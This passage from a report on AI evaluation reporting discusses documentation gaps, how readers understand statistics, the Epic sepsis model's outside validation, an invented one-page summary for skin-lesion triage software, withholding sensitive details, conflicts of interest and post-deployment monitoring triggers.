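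The best evidence on existing reports comes from Evaluation Cards, a tool that Reuel and colleagues designed after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It gathers published results and shows, for each one, whether another team could rerun the test, how much documentation the benchmark has, who reported the result, and whether readers can compare it with other results. A research view lists missing settings by name, and the default view uses plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The tool gives no grades or pass marks.

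Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party reported results, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers supplied 0.0%. Results for agents never included the limits the agent worked under. Deployers need to know those limits because an agent that had ten hours for each task in the test may do much worse with ten minutes.

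Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but this figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented. The tool takes most of its descriptions from automatically generated cards, and it had cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The others will tend to score low even if their original papers describe them well.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, offers templates that a provider could fill in. The basic template for models requires only enough information to identify the model. Intended use and evaluation are optional, so a provider could follow the template without publishing any test results. A more detailed default version recommends including both. The templates cover models but not the systems around them, so they have no obvious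 place for the triage software's cut-off.

### How readers understand results

Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers, and they suggest separate versions for different audiences. Experiments in other fields support short, standard formats. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch gave people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. Some got the usual small print with each advertisement, and others got a one-page table of benefits and side effects. Of those with the table, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those with the small print.

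Shortening a document doesn't ensure that readers will understand it. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010), 764 people answered questions about companies' privacy policies. They answered more accurately with a standardised table or short standardised text than with the full policy. A "layered" notice, which puts a short summary above the full text, did not bring the same improvement. One likely reason is that each company chose what to put in its summary. A provider that writes its own summary of an AI test has the same freedom.

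Counts are easier to reason with than percentages. *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998) reports a study in which 48 doctors estimated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The doctors got 10% of the answers right when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts of patients. The triage company could therefore write: "Of 1,000 patients, 20 have melanoma. The software flags 18 of them and 118 of the 980 patients with harmless lesions." A doctor can see from this that most flagged patients don't have melanoma, which is easy to miss in "90% sensitivity, 88% specificity".

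Even when the doctors were given counts, more than half of their answers were wrong, so the report should also state the conclusion that about 2 in 15 flagged patients have melanoma. Precision is lower where melanoma is rarer, so a provider could add a second set of counts for practices that see fewer cases. For example, if 10 in 1,000 patients had melanoma, the software would flag 9 of those 10 and 119 patients without melanoma, so about 1 in 14 flagged patients would have it.

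Confidence intervals confuse even people who use them at work. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) showed 120 researchers six false statements about an interval, and the researchers accepted more than three on average. Practice managers are unlikely to do better. They still need to know how far off the result could be, so a summary can call the interval a "likely range" and leave the exact definition to the full report.

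Readers also misuse intervals when they compare two systems, so a report that makes such a comparison should give the interval for the difference between their scores. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their intervals overlap, and the second model may be no better. However, two intervals can overlap even when the data show a difference. With 830 and 870 correct answers out of 1,000, the intervals still overlap slightly (80.5–85.2% and 84.8–88.9%), but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 points, which excludes zero.

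Single grades work well for ranking products. Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018) showed about 12,000 people in 12 countries sets of three similar foods and asked them to rank the foods by nutritional quality. Of the labels tested, Nutri-Score, a coloured letter from A to E, helped the most, and a label with numbers and percentages helped the least. Some caution is needed because the team included people who had developed Nutri-Score. A grade could also help a buyer rank ten triage products, but like any combined score, it would hide the balance between missed melanomas and false alarms. A green "pass" would also look the same for a model that barely met its minimum as for one that easily exceeded it.

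These experiments concern drugs, privacy policies, diseases and food, and there seem to be no similar ones with AI evaluation reports. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed liked Evaluation Cards, and one called the time they saved "huge", but the researchers have not yet systematically tested how well the cards work for readers. A researcher could test this cheaply by giving each of 200 practice managers one of two summaries of the same results and asking how many melanomas the software would miss in 1,000 patients.

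### The Epic sepsis model

A reader can understand a report and still be misled if the test doesn't match how the system will work in practice. This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021. Its developer, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, had reported AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83.

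In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. These are the counts at a cut-off within the range that Epic recommended:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
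| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis onset. When they included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, staff may have ordered tests or begun treatment, and the model's scores could reflect those orders. A model can therefore score well while adding little to what doctors already know.

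Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before clinical use.

A hospital could have discovered much of this before buying. It could have asked for the four counts at the recommended cut-off, and asked whether they included scores produced after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. It would still have needed to test the model on its own patients, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and how quickly staff order tests.

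### What a local test can show

The practices could have the triage software score every photograph for a month without showing staff the scores, so that staff refer patients as they do now. Among 1,000 patients, the practices could expect about 20 melanomas. Suppose the software flags 18 of them and 118 of the 980 benign lesions.

The interval for specificity would run from 85.8% to 89.9%, entirely above the 85% minimum. The interval for sensitivity would run from 70% to 97%, which is too wide to judge whether sensitivity is acceptable. So a month is long enough to find out whether the software would send too many patients to the urgent clinic and whether nurses' photographs are good enough, but too short to find out how many melanomas it misses. To measure that, the practices could pool results with others, or run the software on stored photographs of melanomas that local hospitals have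 confirmed. They would also have to wait, since an unflagged melanoma may go undiagnosed for months.

### A one-page summary

The practices would decide on a local trial after reading a summary like the one below. It is invented, like the rest of the example, and "we" means the company. It is based on the earlier assumption that 20 of the 200 melanomas were in patients with dark skin.

| Skin-lesion triage software | Version 1.0, summary dated 1 December 2026 |
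|---|---|
| Use | Sorting adults in general practice who have a worrying skin lesion. Staff refer every flagged patient urgently. The software flags a lesion at a predicted risk of 3% or more. |
| Do not use for | Diagnosis, decisions about surgery, or photographs that patients take at home. Doctors should assess patients with dark skin as they do now. |
| Results | We tested 10,000 patients. Of 200 with melanoma, the software flagged 180 and missed 20. Of 9,800 with harmless lesions, it flagged 1,176. About 2 in 15 flagged patients had melanoma. |
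| Missed melanomas: narrow pass | The software had to find at least 85% of melanomas, so that a missed melanoma spreads in no more than 3 patients in 10,000. It found 90% (likely range 85.1% to 93.4%). Another accepted method of calculating the range gives "inconclusive". |
| False alarms: pass | The software had to leave at least 85% of harmless lesions unflagged, so that the urgent clinic can cope. It left 88% unflagged (likely range 87.3% to 88.6%). |
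| Known failures | In blurred, dark copies of the photographs, it found 162 of the 200 melanomas. In patients with dark skin, it found 12 of 20. It overstates high risks: where it predicted about 50%, 30% had melanoma. |
| Not tested | Other skin cancers, hair or glare over the lesion, and whether patients get treatment sooner. |
| Test again if | We change the model. You change the camera or the cut-off. In a month, the software flags more than 167 or fewer than 103 patients in 1,000. In a quarter, you learn of 12 or more missed melanomas. Follow-up shows that more than one missed melanoma in ten spreads. |
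| Who tested it | We did. No outside organisation has repeated the test. |

The summary leaves out AUROC, expected calibration error and the masking test, because none of them would change what the practices do. They belong in the full report, along with the reason for each threshold and the date the company set it.

Patients with dark skin are excluded because the software found only 12 of 20 melanomas in this group, and the interval for that result, 39% to 78%, is entirely below the minimum. The exclusion protects these patients from a false all-clear, but it also means they don't benefit from the software, so the company should say when it will test enough of them to reconsider the exclusion.

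### What an evaluator may withhold

Publishing every detail of an evaluation can spoil the test or help an attacker. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises against publishing data with dangerous content, details of successful attacks, and test questions that developers could train on. It suggests giving the public enough detail to understand the result, sharing sensitive details under controls with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and telling the developer about the flaws it has to fix.

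Test questions are the most common case. The Canadian proposal is to publish some and keep the rest private, which also lets the evaluator detect contamination. If a model scores 82% on the published questions and 64% on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the published ones in training. The proportion to keep private is still disputed, but the department thinks it must be large because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

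When a report leaves out details, the deployer needs to know that they are missing, why, and what to do about it. For a customer service chatbot, an evaluator could write: "In 7 of 200 attempts, we got the chatbot to reveal another customer's address. We have given the method to the provider and do not describe it here. Until the provider fixes the flaw, do not connect the chatbot to customer records." The deployer can act on this without learning how the attack works. If the test questions are private, the evaluator can describe who wrote and checked them, what subjects they cover and how many there are, and add a few made-up examples.

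The evaluator should also distinguish results it withheld from tests it didn't run. "We do not report results for medical questions" could mean either, and a clinic could guess wrong. A provider that withholds results for commercial reasons should say so, because a reader who sees "withheld for safety" will assume that publication would be dangerous. Where readers can't see the evidence, the best substitute is a statement from an independent body that has seen it, as STREAM proposes for tests of chemical and biological ability.

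### Conflicts of interest

The triage company gains from a pass. An outside firm may have an interest too, if the company pays it and could take its next contract elsewhere. The disclosure of such ties that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks for has to be specific, because "independent evaluator" is too vague to be useful. A report should answer these questions:

- Who paid for the test, and does the evaluator do other work for the provider?
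- Who chose the test cases, the metrics and the thresholds?
- Could the provider read the report before publication, and could it change or block it?
- Has anyone run other tests of the same version that the report leaves out?

The question about blocking is the most revealing, because if the provider could have suppressed a fail, readers might never have seen one. That makes a published pass weaker evidence, even if the evaluator was honest. The practices can avoid this by commissioning the test themselves, as the health service did with its evaluation of DERM, or by requiring in the purchase contract that the provider hand over every result.

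Most deployers will still have to work with reports from providers. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* recommends that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. A company with an interest in the outcome can do this as easily as anyone else, and readers can then check the results against the explanation.

### Updates and monitoring

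A report describes one version of a system. Amironesei and Dunietz want documentation to match the latest version of the model and to give the date of its own last update. The default version of their template also requires a version number for the document itself, because authors may correct a report even when the model stays the same. For the triage software, the simplest safeguard is a rule that a new version has no verdict until the company has tested it. The company can start by rerunning the stored photographs, which takes hours, but the final verdict requires photographs the company hasn't used before.

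Deployers of language models have less control because a provider may change the model without changing the product name. A company that uses such a model to draft letters could keep 300 of its own past cases with agreed answers, rerun them every month and after each announced update, and compare the results case by case. It should also ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes.

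The conditions of use can change without an update to the model. The practices might buy new phones, or a public campaign might bring in many more people with harmless moles. The practices can use the company's test results to work out in advance what normal use should look like and when to worry.

| What they count | Expected | Trigger | Reason for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients each month | 136 | More than 167 | The urgent clinic is full |
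| Flagged patients each month | 136 | Fewer than 103 | Three standard deviations below normal |
| Missed melanomas each quarter | 6 of 60 | 12 or more | Doctors without software would miss as many |

The number of flags is easy to count and available immediately, but it is a poor guide to safety. If the software started missing every melanoma but raised as many false alarms as before, flags would fall from 136 to 118 per 1,000 patients. That is well inside the normal range, so a dashboard that showed only the flag rate would not reveal the failure.

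The practices therefore need to count missed melanomas as well. Sending a random sample of unflagged patients to a dermatologist would be slow, because only about one in 430 has melanoma. Regular checks against the hospital's pathology records would use no appointments, but they would find each miss only after somebody had diagnosed the melanoma. With a trigger of 12 misses in a quarter, software that still misses 10% of melanomas would set off a false alarm about once every 70 quarters. If the miss rate rose to 20%, the trigger would go off in slightly more than half of quarters, so the practices would probably notice within six months. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

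Each trigger also needs an action and a person responsible for it. If monthly flags exceed 167, a manager might check for new cameras and a change in the mix of patients before calling the company. If missed melanomas reach 12 in a quarter, the practices should stop relying on the software that day and let doctors refer patients as they did before, while the company investigates. Staff can only do this if they still know how to work without the software, so the practices should plan for that before they switch it on.
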